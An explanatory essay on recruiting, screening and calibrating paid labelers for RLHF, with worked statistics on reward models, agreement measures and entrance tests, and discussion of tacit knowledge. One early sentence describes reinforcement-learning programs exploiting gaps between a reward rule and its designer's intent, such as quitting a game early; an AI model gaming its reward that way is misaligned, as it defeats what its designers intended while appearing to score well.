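# Training, calibrating and managing contracted labelers in RLHF: the judgments that written guidelines leave out

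## How human judgments become training data, and what written guidelines leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to write responses that the second one scores highly. For the best-known models, the people comparing responses are mostly paid workers, known as labelers, annotators or raters.

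RLHF addresses a difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward and a designer has to write the rule that computes the reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that success is hard to define formally and that programs exploit differences between the rule and what the designer intended, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. Writing the rule is even harder for a chatbot, because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to someone who has just lost a job. Most people who see two such replies can pick the better one, though. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

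### From a choice to a score

One item of training data consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a labeler's choice between them. The labeler's reasons are not used in training. In some interfaces, labelers also rate how strong their preference is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the researchers reduced the ratings to A or B before training on them.

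From many thousands of such choices, developers train a reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a response to a given prompt. The scores relate to the choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which each item has a hidden positive strength p and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, turns this into the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

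Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the data. If A scores 2 points higher than B and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores toward each other. If labelers choose the shorter response 70% of the time over a large set of similar pairs, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the shorter response. Labelers who chose it 30% of the time on the same pairs would produce an equal gap in favor of the longer response.

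In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model has learned what its labelers preferred, so the first group of labelers would produce a terser chatbot and the second a wordier one. The written guidelines are not among the reward model's inputs, so they affect it only by changing labelers' choices. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether professional labelers who are given a set of preferences to apply follow those instructions or their own values.

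### Three parties and a borderline case

Three parties are usually involved in producing a label. Researchers at the AI developer decide what they want the model to do, a data vendor recruits and manages the labelers and sells their work to the developer, and the labelers read the pairs and choose. In Lambert's account, the buyer and the vendor first settle a contract and then agree on detailed instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. The data arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are used for further calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. They expect this even though the instructions were finished before the first batch arrived, which suggests that written instructions alone aren't enough to calibrate labelers.

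An invented case shows what a written guideline can miss. The guideline is "prefer the more helpful response," and a user asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Response A is correct but heavily hedged. It opens with a reminder that it is not medical advice, says that most adults can take both at normal doses, lists stomach ulcers and kidney disease as reasons for caution, and ends by sending the user to a pharmacist. Response B is one line saying yes, most adults can, at the normal dose of each.

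One labeler picks B because the user asked a yes-or-no question and B answers it. Another picks A because B could harm a user who has an ulcer. Neither has broken the guideline. If the researchers added the line "penalize unnecessary hedging," the two labelers would still disagree about whether the ulcer warning is unnecessary. If the researchers instead ruled that B is better, that would settle this pair, but labelers would still have to decide which other pairs are similar enough for the ruling to apply. Those might include questions about combining ibuprofen with alcohol, taking two antidepressants together, or whether a borrowed ladder will hold a heavy man. Each new rule contains a word that somebody has to interpret, and OpenAI acknowledged as early as 2019 that its own instructions did not fully define the task.

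It is not even obvious what sort of problem this is. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labeling quality, interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling teams, and sorted the sources of bad labels into five:

- error, where the labeler did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little to fix the answer;
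- impossibility, where the item itself contains too little;
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the labeler's values or assumptions;
- identity, where the wrong sort of labeler did the work, such as an AI model on a task meant to capture human preferences.

The ibuprofen pair fits at least three of these. "Helpful" is ambiguous, nobody knows whether this user has an ulcer, and people differ in how much caution they want from a machine. All three show up the same way, as two labelers giving different answers.

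### Unpublished, unwritten, and hard to put into words

What would let a labeler choose as the researcher would may be missing from the guidelines in three quite different ways.

Sometimes the guidance is written down, but outsiders have not seen it. The developer may have an internal page on hedging in medical answers that every labeler reads. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some labeling instructions have been published, and the popular example is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When the instructions stay internal, labelers have all the guidance they need, but outsiders cannot tell what the labels mean.

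In other cases, someone stated or demonstrated a rule, but nobody wrote it down. For example, a researcher might say on a call that labelers should prefer the short answer unless the user mentions an illness. A team lead then repeats this to twenty labelers, and no one else hears it. The rule fits in one sentence, but it is missing from the record because no one took a note or noticed there was anything to note.

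Some of what guidelines leave out is hard to write down because the person who knows it cannot fully put it into words. This is usually called tacit knowledge, and the idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and can ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. She attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts that she knows only through their result. Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. People recognize a familiar face at once, though any description they could give would fit many other faces. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they can't use the lists until they have practiced applying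 them at the bedside under a teacher.

Polanyi argued that a teacher who gives examples still relies on the learner to work out what they have in common, and so to discover something the teacher could not tell. The same is true of labeling guidelines, even those with forty worked examples. But Polanyi did not rule out putting some of this knowledge into words later. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and can help in training, though he held that such analysis is always incomplete. A labeler who realizes afterwards that the opening disclaimer put her off can likewise state part of what she knew.

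In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge by following laboratories' attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working device. Respondents described two attempts to learn from a middleman who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself, and both failed. A data vendor that relays a researcher's wishes may be in a similar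 position to that middleman.

The source laboratories did not always know what mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

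This case needs cautious reading, because Collins's physicists were competitors who withheld information. One told him that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth," and another said that a published article is never enough to let anyone else build the device. Some of what the papers lacked could therefore have been written down. Collins did not rule out that a laboratory could succeed by working from publications, and he expected his case to fit his thesis unusually well because the field was new and experimental. He also mentions a later article detailed enough to give manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances.

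In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge broadly as whatever passes between scientists through personal contact and has not been, or cannot be, set out in words, formulae or diagrams. He finds at least five kinds. The first is knowledge that people conceal or have no space to print. The second comes from what he calls mismatched salience, where the expert does not realize that the learner needs telling and the learner does not know what to ask. The third is knowledge that people can convey only by pointing. The fourth consists of habits that matter without anyone recognizing that they do. The fifth consists of abilities that people exercise without knowing how, such as speaking their native language correctly.

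Western laboratories failed for about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. A group in Glasgow managed it in June 1999, during a second visit from a member of the Moscow team. He had taught them to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to make trial runs in a poorer vacuum, either of which a paper could have reported in a sentence. They had also learned from him how much grease to put on the thread, for which no vocabulary existed, and how much patience the work took. Abilities of the kind people use to speak their native language played no major part. Even in this prominent example of tacit knowledge, people could have put into words much of what they passed on in person, but had not done so.

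Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) builds this into the definition. It separates relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could describe if they made the effort, from somatic knowledge, such as balancing on a bicycle, and from collective knowledge, which people have by belonging to a society. The economists Cowan, David and Foray also doubted the term, and their paper *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to how their colleagues were using it. Similar skepticism is useful in labeling, because a company that calls its labelers' judgment tacit may only mean that nobody has written it down.

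These omissions need different remedies. The internal page on hedging only needs to be published. Someone needs to write down the remark made on the call, and a labeler may need to ask the reason for it. Labelers learn how much caution is too much through practice on shared cases, in which they and a researcher judge the same pairs and discuss the ones where they differ. If a judgment depends on knowing how a sentence will sound to nurses, or to teenagers in Lagos, it may be more practical to hire people who know. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for both ambiguity and subjectivity, which is sound advice for judgments that can be put into words but less useful for the rest.

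Labeling is harder than laser building in one respect. People learning to build a laser can tell whether they have succeeded by whether it works, but a labeler who judges a hedged answer correctly gets no such confirmation. Collins describes the same problem in disputed experiments, where scientists cannot tell who did the experiment competently without first agreeing on what the result should have been.

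### Agreement, reliability and validity

For want of such a test, labeling teams compare people with one another. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

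For example, two labelers might each choose response A half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. By chance, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both would choose B on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The same 73% agreement can mean much less when one label is far more common than the other. If two labelers mark single responses as safe or unsafe, and each marks 80% of them safe, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.05 / 0.32, or about 0.16. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and find no settled threshold for a good value on any of them, including kappa.

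Agreement between labelers is evidence that their judgments are repeatable (reliability), but it doesn't show that the judgments measure what the researchers intended (validity). If a team lead has told all twenty labelers to prefer short answers, they will pick B in the ibuprofen case almost every time, with a kappa near 1, even if the researchers wanted warnings about ulcers included. High agreement within one team can also hide disagreement between teams. Harvey and colleagues found that most of the labeling managers they interviewed knew high agreement did not imply correct labels, but pursued it anyway because outsiders expected to see it.

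Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. If the aim is to record what different people like, two labelers who disagree about the hedged answer have both done the job properly, and Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement may mean little for such tasks. If the aim is to apply the researchers' standard, at least one of them is wrong. It helps to show the same person the same pair again some weeks later. A labeler who picks A both times probably holds a view about caution, and one who switches may be guessing. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported such a test.

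## Selecting and training new labelers

Researchers who want labelers to apply a particular standard have to teach it during onboarding, the selection and training of new labelers, before they can collect usable labels. They usually begin by judging some items themselves and drafting instructions from the experience. They or the data vendor then test candidates, train them on items the researchers have already labeled, and keep those who agree with the researchers' labels. The examples, the corrections and the choice of whom to keep convey much of the standard, and none of that has to appear in the written guidelines.

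The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI and Meta and date from 2019 to 2023, so either company may work quite differently today.

### Learning from the researchers' answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of OpenAI's early attempts to train a language model on human choices. Labelers working through Scale AI, a data vendor, read a snippet of fiction and picked the best of four continuations. For one task, the written instructions were only a few lines long. Labelers were to choose the most positive and happy continuation, consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and never choose anything sexually explicit or offensive. They also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves (elsewhere the paper gives the figure as about 100). OpenAI acknowledged that,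 because labelers also learned from these examples, its instructions did not fully define the task.

Suppose a labeler must choose between two continuations. In one, a grieving widow laughs at a joke, and in the other, a policeman greets three strangers politely. A labeler who has only the instructions must guess whether the laugh outweighs the grief. A labeler who has also seen examples in which the researchers chose the widow in two similar cases will probably choose her again. She may have concluded that jokes count for a lot, or only that politeness counts for little, since the examples are consistent with both.

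Examples were not enough when the task was summarizing Reddit posts. When choosing among four summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, and two labelers 46%. The difference between 38% and 46% could be due to chance, since the researchers checked only 100 items, but it fits their conclusion that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The instructions penalized made-up information, which a labeler can check for quickly by looking for sentences copied straight from the post.

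OpenAI's next project used the same kind of posts and put far more effort into the labelers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed disagreements with them, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. The recruits came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. In paid training, they all worked on the same set of comparisons, and after some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

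This project's written guidelines are fairly detailed. They list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. But the researchers deliberately left part of the standard to training. They told labelers that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another, and that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website." A recruit who chose a complete but clumsy summary might see that the researchers had preferred a smoother one, read the reason, and adjust. Polanyi's medical students learned to use their lists of symptoms in much the same way.

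Labelers' agreement with researchers seems to have improved a lot from 2019 to 2020. In 2020, labelers choosing between two summaries agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In 2019, labelers agreed with researchers only 38% of the time, but they had four options, so guessing would give 25% agreement rather than 50%. Corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, agreement between labelers and researchers rose from (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17 to (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54. Agreement among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, so the task had probably not become much easier. Onboarding may not explain all of the improvement, because the 2020 team also collected labels differently. In 2019, OpenAI collected them continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to catch poor labelers in time. The 2020 team collected them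 in large batches and kept giving labelers feedback long after they had started.

### Keeping people who already agree

Stiennon and colleagues trained their recruits and also rejected some of them, and their figures don't separate the two effects. Selection can pass on a standard without any teaching. Suppose the researchers prefer the one-line answer in the ibuprofen pair. They put ten similar pairs into an entrance test, tell candidates nothing about hedging, and keep those who mostly make the same choices as the researchers. The people they keep were already impatient with disclaimers when they applied, and the written guideline is still "prefer the more helpful response."

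A second laboratory with the same guideline but more cautious researchers would keep the people the first turned away. The two laboratories would then collect opposite labels on hedged medical answers, and an outsider could not detect the difference by comparing their documents.

That is how selection could work in principle. How much it matters in practice is harder to say, and the best place to look is OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which the company described in 2022. Candidates did four things:

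- They flagged prompts and responses as sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked model responses by quality, and OpenAI compared these rankings with the researchers' too.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

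OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. They ended up with a team of about 40.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of labelers from the same vendors without screening them. The two groups mostly judged alike, which suggests that screening did not strongly affect the judgments. The unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened ones, and both groups greatly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. But the comparison is coarse. The screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, and with a gap that wide, people with quite different views on hedging could easily pick the same winner.

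In a related result, Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model did not improve when they left out the work of labelers with lower agreement rates. However, those labelers had already passed the entrance threshold, and leaving them out also meant training on less data. The finding is a reason to doubt the value of a second round of screening, but it is weaker evidence about the first.

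### How much 31 questions can show

Meta gave more exact pass marks for Llama 2, its 2023 family of models. Candidates sat a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. They also answered 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking responses. To pass, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and write two good answers of their own. Candidates also responded to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded these responses by hand.

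Another test had 31 questions on the quality of responses. Members of the team answered them first, and a candidate had to agree with the team on at least 27 (87%) to pass.

Some arithmetic shows how well a test of this size works. Let p be the candidate's true agreement rate, the share of all such questions on which she would agree with the team. If p is the same for every question and the questions are independent, her chance of passing follows the binomial distribution:

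P(pass) = the sum, for k from 27 to 31, of C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k)

Here C(31, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 31.

| True agreement with the team | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 59,000 |
| 70% | 2% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% |

A candidate who guesses at random between two options will almost certainly fail, and one who answers 70% of questions correctly on average is very unlikely to pass. The test is much worse at telling 80% from 90%. Nearly a quarter of candidates at 80% pass, and about a fifth of those at 90% fail. With 100 questions and the same pass mark of 87%, about 5% of candidates at 80% and 88% of those at 90% would pass, but a longer test takes more time to write and to sit.

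Who ends up on the team also depends on who applies. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 80 have a true rate of agreement with the team of 80%, ten are at 70% and ten are at 90%. About 27 pass, and about 18 of those are 80% candidates who scored at least 87% on the test by luck. At work, they will agree with the team 80% of the time. A manager who sees the lower figure might suspect carelessness or a change in how they apply the guidelines, even though their judgment has not changed.

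A total score also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. A candidate might agree with the team on 95% of ordinary questions but always prefer the more heavily hedged medical answer, which the team always marks down. If two of the 31 questions are of that kind, she gets both wrong and needs 27 of the other 29 to pass. She has about an 82% chance of doing so, and the team would then hire a labeler with a high score who misjudges every such medical question by its own standard.

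The team also has to agree on the answers before it can mark anyone else's. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries 73% of the time. At that rate, a researcher taking a 31-question test marked by a colleague would have about a 5% chance of passing. Presumably, either Meta's questions were clearer than OpenAI's pairs of summaries, or its team settled the answers by discussion. A fair test needs questions with settled answers, and those are unlikely to be the borderline cases where new labelers most need the researchers' judgment.

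### When the researchers don't speak the language

A more recent project at Meta needed labelers in far more languages than its researchers spoke. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had labelers rate how close a model's responses came to those of a native speaker in 47 language varieties, from Swahili to romanized Urdu. They later trained a model on some of these ratings and used it as a reward model.

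The team began much as OpenAI had, by trying the task themselves. In a pilot, they judged whether the tone of a response suited the local culture, in five languages that team members spoke, and struggled to agree reliably even with each other. After they rewrote the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and improved the labeling tool, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale rose from 75% to 84% across the five languages. In German it rose from 74% to 92%, but in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because the team made several changes at once, the figures don't show which ones helped or why agreement fell in Italian.

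The project screened more than 1,000 people, with tests to filter out unreliable ones. It also trained one or two expert labelers in each language, who gave the others feedback and supplied gold answers for some of the items. In a language that none of the researchers spoke, the expert did what OpenAI's researchers had done for summaries. Labelers in that language learned the expert's judgment, which the researchers could influence only through the guidelines and the expert's training. That seems appropriate for judging whether a joke sounds natural in Nepali, since the expert has knowledge that the researchers lack.

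### Whose judgment labelers should apply

Anthropic went further in 2022 and largely gave up the idea that labelers should copy anyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the paper by Bai and colleagues describing the company's approach. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that many varied judgments would be about as good value for money as a smaller set, checked and filtered more closely.

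This was still a kind of selection, since people who write sophisticated dialogues may share other tastes. The researchers kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own. But workers didn't have to agree with the researchers about disclaimers to keep the job.

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the better approach depends on why a developer asks people for judgments. Coyne distinguishes three reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

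Under extension, labelers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A labeler who departs from what the designers would have said has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her. The case for this is strongest where the company must answer for the result. If a chatbot's advice about painkillers hurts somebody, the public will blame the developer rather than the labeler, so it is reasonable for the developer to decide how much caution it wants and to hire people who will apply that decision. Entrance tests and worked examples then make sense, and labelers don't need to share the researchers' taste if they can predict it. But when designers disagree with each other, as OpenAI's researchers often did about summaries, labelers have no single judgment to extend until somebody makes a ruling.

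When labels serve as evidence, labelers know something that the designers don't. A pharmacist knows whether two drugs are safe together, and a developer that dismissed her for disagreeing with its researchers would lose the knowledge it hired her for. If the question is what the public finds offensive, the developer needs a pool of labelers that resembles the public. Having several labelers judge the same item also helps. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them.

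Labelers' disagreements with researchers are not fully independent in practice. On one part of Stiennon and colleagues' data, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the majority of three labelers would have agreed with the researchers 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, because the labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Some of this overlap is expected, since some comparisons are harder than others. But training everyone on the same examples probably adds to it, so a developer that wants independent evidence has a reason to train labelers less.

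The argument from authority is that some choices should count because of who makes them. There may be no correct answer to how much a machine should warn people, and the decision affects millions of users who had no say in choosing the researchers. Coyne imagines the labelers as a small legislature. The developer would pick its members at random or to represent the population, and would agree to respect their decisions even when it would have chosen differently. This is a serious argument against leaving such questions to the staff of one company, but it doesn't describe contracted labeling, and Coyne accepts that a lone labeler has no such authority. A developer that wanted labelers to have this authority could not fairly select them for agreeing with its researchers.

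Real projects mix these aims. OpenAI asked InstructGPT candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, and Coyne sees a conflict between this question and the rest of the project, which aimed at the researchers' own preferences. A more charitable reading, which Coyne allows for in general, is that researchers may want labelers to track a standard outside the research team, such as what a particular group finds insulting. But then agreement with the researchers' flags was a poor way to choose labelers, because a Bangladeshi candidate who flagged an insult the researchers had missed would have scored lower for it.

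The instructions for InstructGPT also left this question open. OpenAI asked labelers to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that labelers could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own idea of harm. OpenAI had marked candidates' answers against its researchers' answers, and candidates who saw how they had been marked could have worked out from that whose view counted.

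Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing labelers separately for each. For the ibuprofen pair, a pharmacist could check the facts, labelers trained by the researchers could apply the company's policy on warnings, and a representative sample of users could say how much caution they want from a machine. That would cost more than asking one person which response is better. Someone at the company would also have to decide how much each answer counts.

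## Calibration sessions and conversations with researchers

Labelers who have passed an entrance test still disagree, often about cases that the written guidelines don't settle. Teams deal with these disagreements in calibration sessions. Everyone labels the same items alone, then the group discusses the ones they labeled differently. If they can't agree on an item, a researcher or team lead decides, and the labelers apply that decision to similar items in their own work. The team then repeats the exercise with new items.

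Labelers have to make their first choices alone because one who has already heard the team lead's opinion may just repeat it, and nobody would find out that she would have chosen differently.

### One disputed pair

In a hypothetical session, ten labelers judge the ibuprofen pair. Six choose B, the one-line yes, and four choose A, the correct but heavily hedged answer. On a call the next day, one of the four argues that A's ulcer warning could keep somebody out of hospital. A colleague replies that the same warning is on the packet. Another of the four admits that she picked A because B looked too short to be a proper answer. She changes her mind when someone points out that the guidelines contain nothing about length.

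The other three don't change their minds, so the researcher rules that B is better. She explains that the user asked a simple question and gave no sign of being at unusual risk. She adds that the disclaimer at the top of A annoyed her most, and that she would have picked A if it had opened with "yes" and kept the line about ulcers. That evening the team lead adds a sentence to the guidelines: "Prefer the short answer to a medical question unless the user mentions an illness." The next morning, a labeler asks in the chat room about a user who has been drinking and wants to take paracetamol. The researcher replies "Warn them," but nobody adds that to the guidelines.

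A week later, an 82-year-old user asks the same question about ibuprofen and paracetamol. One response is the one-line yes. The other opens with yes and adds that stomach bleeding is more common at his age. A labeler who was on the call remembers the words "unusual risk" and picks the longer response. A labeler who joined the team after the call has only the written sentence, and she picks the shorter response because being 82 isn't an illness.

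The guidelines include only one sentence from the call. The answer about alcohol is in the chat log, where a labeler can find it if she thinks to search. The researcher's reason and her remark about the disclaimer weren't recorded, and the people on the call may remember them differently. None of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since the researcher said it aloud. The team lead could have written down the rest in three more sentences, but recorded only the rule.

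### What teams write down afterwards

Most of the detailed accounts of calibration sessions come from teams that were building or checking tests for AI models, so they are only a rough guide to RLHF. They differ in how much of the discussion goes into the written guidelines. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), labelers worked through about 50 pilot items to expose missing rules, and the team answered their questions and revised the guidelines before the real labeling began. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of four crowdworkers spent an hour discussing items, and the researchers used the discussions to create guidelines for other workers who had not taken part.

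Holding a calibration discussion in a shared document preserves the arguments as well as the outcome, without anyone having to take notes. The labelers for *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, each judged 15 or 30 pilot items and then discussed their disagreements as a group. They also had to reach 80% agreement with the gold labels before starting the main task. One set of labelers, hired through the online platform Prolific, held the discussion in a shared document, where a moderator replied to them.

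Teams also have to decide which disagreements to discuss. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored the same ten responses from 0 to 3 on several qualities and discussed any gap of two points or more. On such a short scale, one rater could score every response a point below the other without triggering a discussion, which is presumably why the procedure includes a separate check for systematic bias. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply content-moderation rules, labelers compared their disagreements with an adjudicator. Since the aim was not to force agreement on ambiguous cases, they also had to learn when to treat a case as undecidable from the rules, an option the researcher in the invented session ruled out by declaring B better.

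For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce team had three contractors rate recordings of a customer-support voice agent, to compare their ratings with an AI rater's. The contractors first scored five recordings alone, rating eight qualities from 1 to 5. They then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and agreed on how to interpret ambiguous parts of the rubric. The team changed none of the rubric's descriptions and captured the notes on interpretation "informally." Anyone who later used the rubric by itself would not have known what the contractors had agreed.

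Even after that agreement, the contractors' ratings differed widely. All three went on to rate the same 209 recordings, so their averages should have been similar if they were applying one standard. On the quality of the audio during interruptions, one averaged 2.24 and another 3.92, and all three ratings fell within a point of each other on only 18% of the recordings. Five recordings may have been too few to reveal the differences. The meeting may also have reduced the disagreement, but the study had no group that skipped it for comparison.

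### How OpenAI's researchers talked to labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, give the best account of calibration in RLHF itself. Their calibration continued after labeling began. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, but 10–20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool that other labelers also judged. The researchers used this overlap to calculate how often labelers agreed, and they could show labelers the cases on which they had differed.

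Labelers could also ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons with one another in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements with individual labelers on video calls. Anyone on the team can read an answer in the chat room, but only one labeler hears what a researcher says on a call, so she may afterward agree with the researcher more often and with her colleagues less often.

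Some of the questions did lead to written guidance. For a related task, scoring single summaries from 1 to 7, the researchers added a list of answers to common questions from the first few labelers. For the comparison task, they had labelers write down what they took each of the two summaries to mean before reading the post. This brought out ambiguities that labelers might have missed if they had already known from the post what the summary was supposed to convey.

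Labelers marked how confident they were in each choice on a nine-point scale, and some people use the top of a scale more freely than others. The researchers allowed for this without talking to labelers or trying to make them use the scale the same way. For each labeler, the researchers worked out the confidence level above which they expected her to agree with them 80% of the time. They then used only the choices above that level when deciding which reward model was best.

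OpenAI continued to guide labelers through conversation on later projects. A team that trained models to summarize whole books rehired many of the same labelers and kept in frequent contact with them on Slack. Often a second labeler gave detailed feedback on a piece of work, and the first could reply. For InstructGPT, the researchers answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and kept the team small partly to make close communication easier. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) lists three ways the researchers guided these labelers: written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples, and "informal conversations." The company acknowledged that the model was therefore aligned with its researchers' preferences as well as its labelers'.

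By the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI was meeting its reviewers every week to answer their questions and clarify its guidance, according to *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The guidelines outlined a few categories rather than giving detailed instructions for every input, because OpenAI could not predict everything that users would type. Some of the guidance was quite general, such as to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. A reviewer unsure whether a topic was controversial could presumably ask at the next meeting. OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post, but no record of the meetings.

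### Why agreement rises after discussion

On the same kind of comparison, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference could easily be due to chance.

It could also be real. Assume that for each pair there is an answer the researchers would settle on if they thought about it long enough. A researcher gives that answer with probability q and a labeler with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

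q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q = 0.84

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.77, which gives p = 0.90

On these assumptions, labelers would apply the researchers' standard more consistently than the researchers did. That is plausible, because the labelers judged summaries for a living and the researchers did so only occasionally. But the calculation assumes that the researchers share one standard, and q may not be well defined if their tastes in summaries differ.

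Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the researchers discussed, or whether the researchers recorded their choices before or after the discussion.

If they recorded them afterwards, which seems the natural reading, agreement could have risen because they had come to understand the task in the same way. One researcher might have pointed out that a summary had the wrong person ending the relationship, which the other had missed, and both would then look for that mistake in future. Agreement could also have risen because one of them gave way to a more senior or stubborn colleague, only to go back to her own view on the next pair. Or they may have remembered which answer they had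 settled on for those particular summaries.

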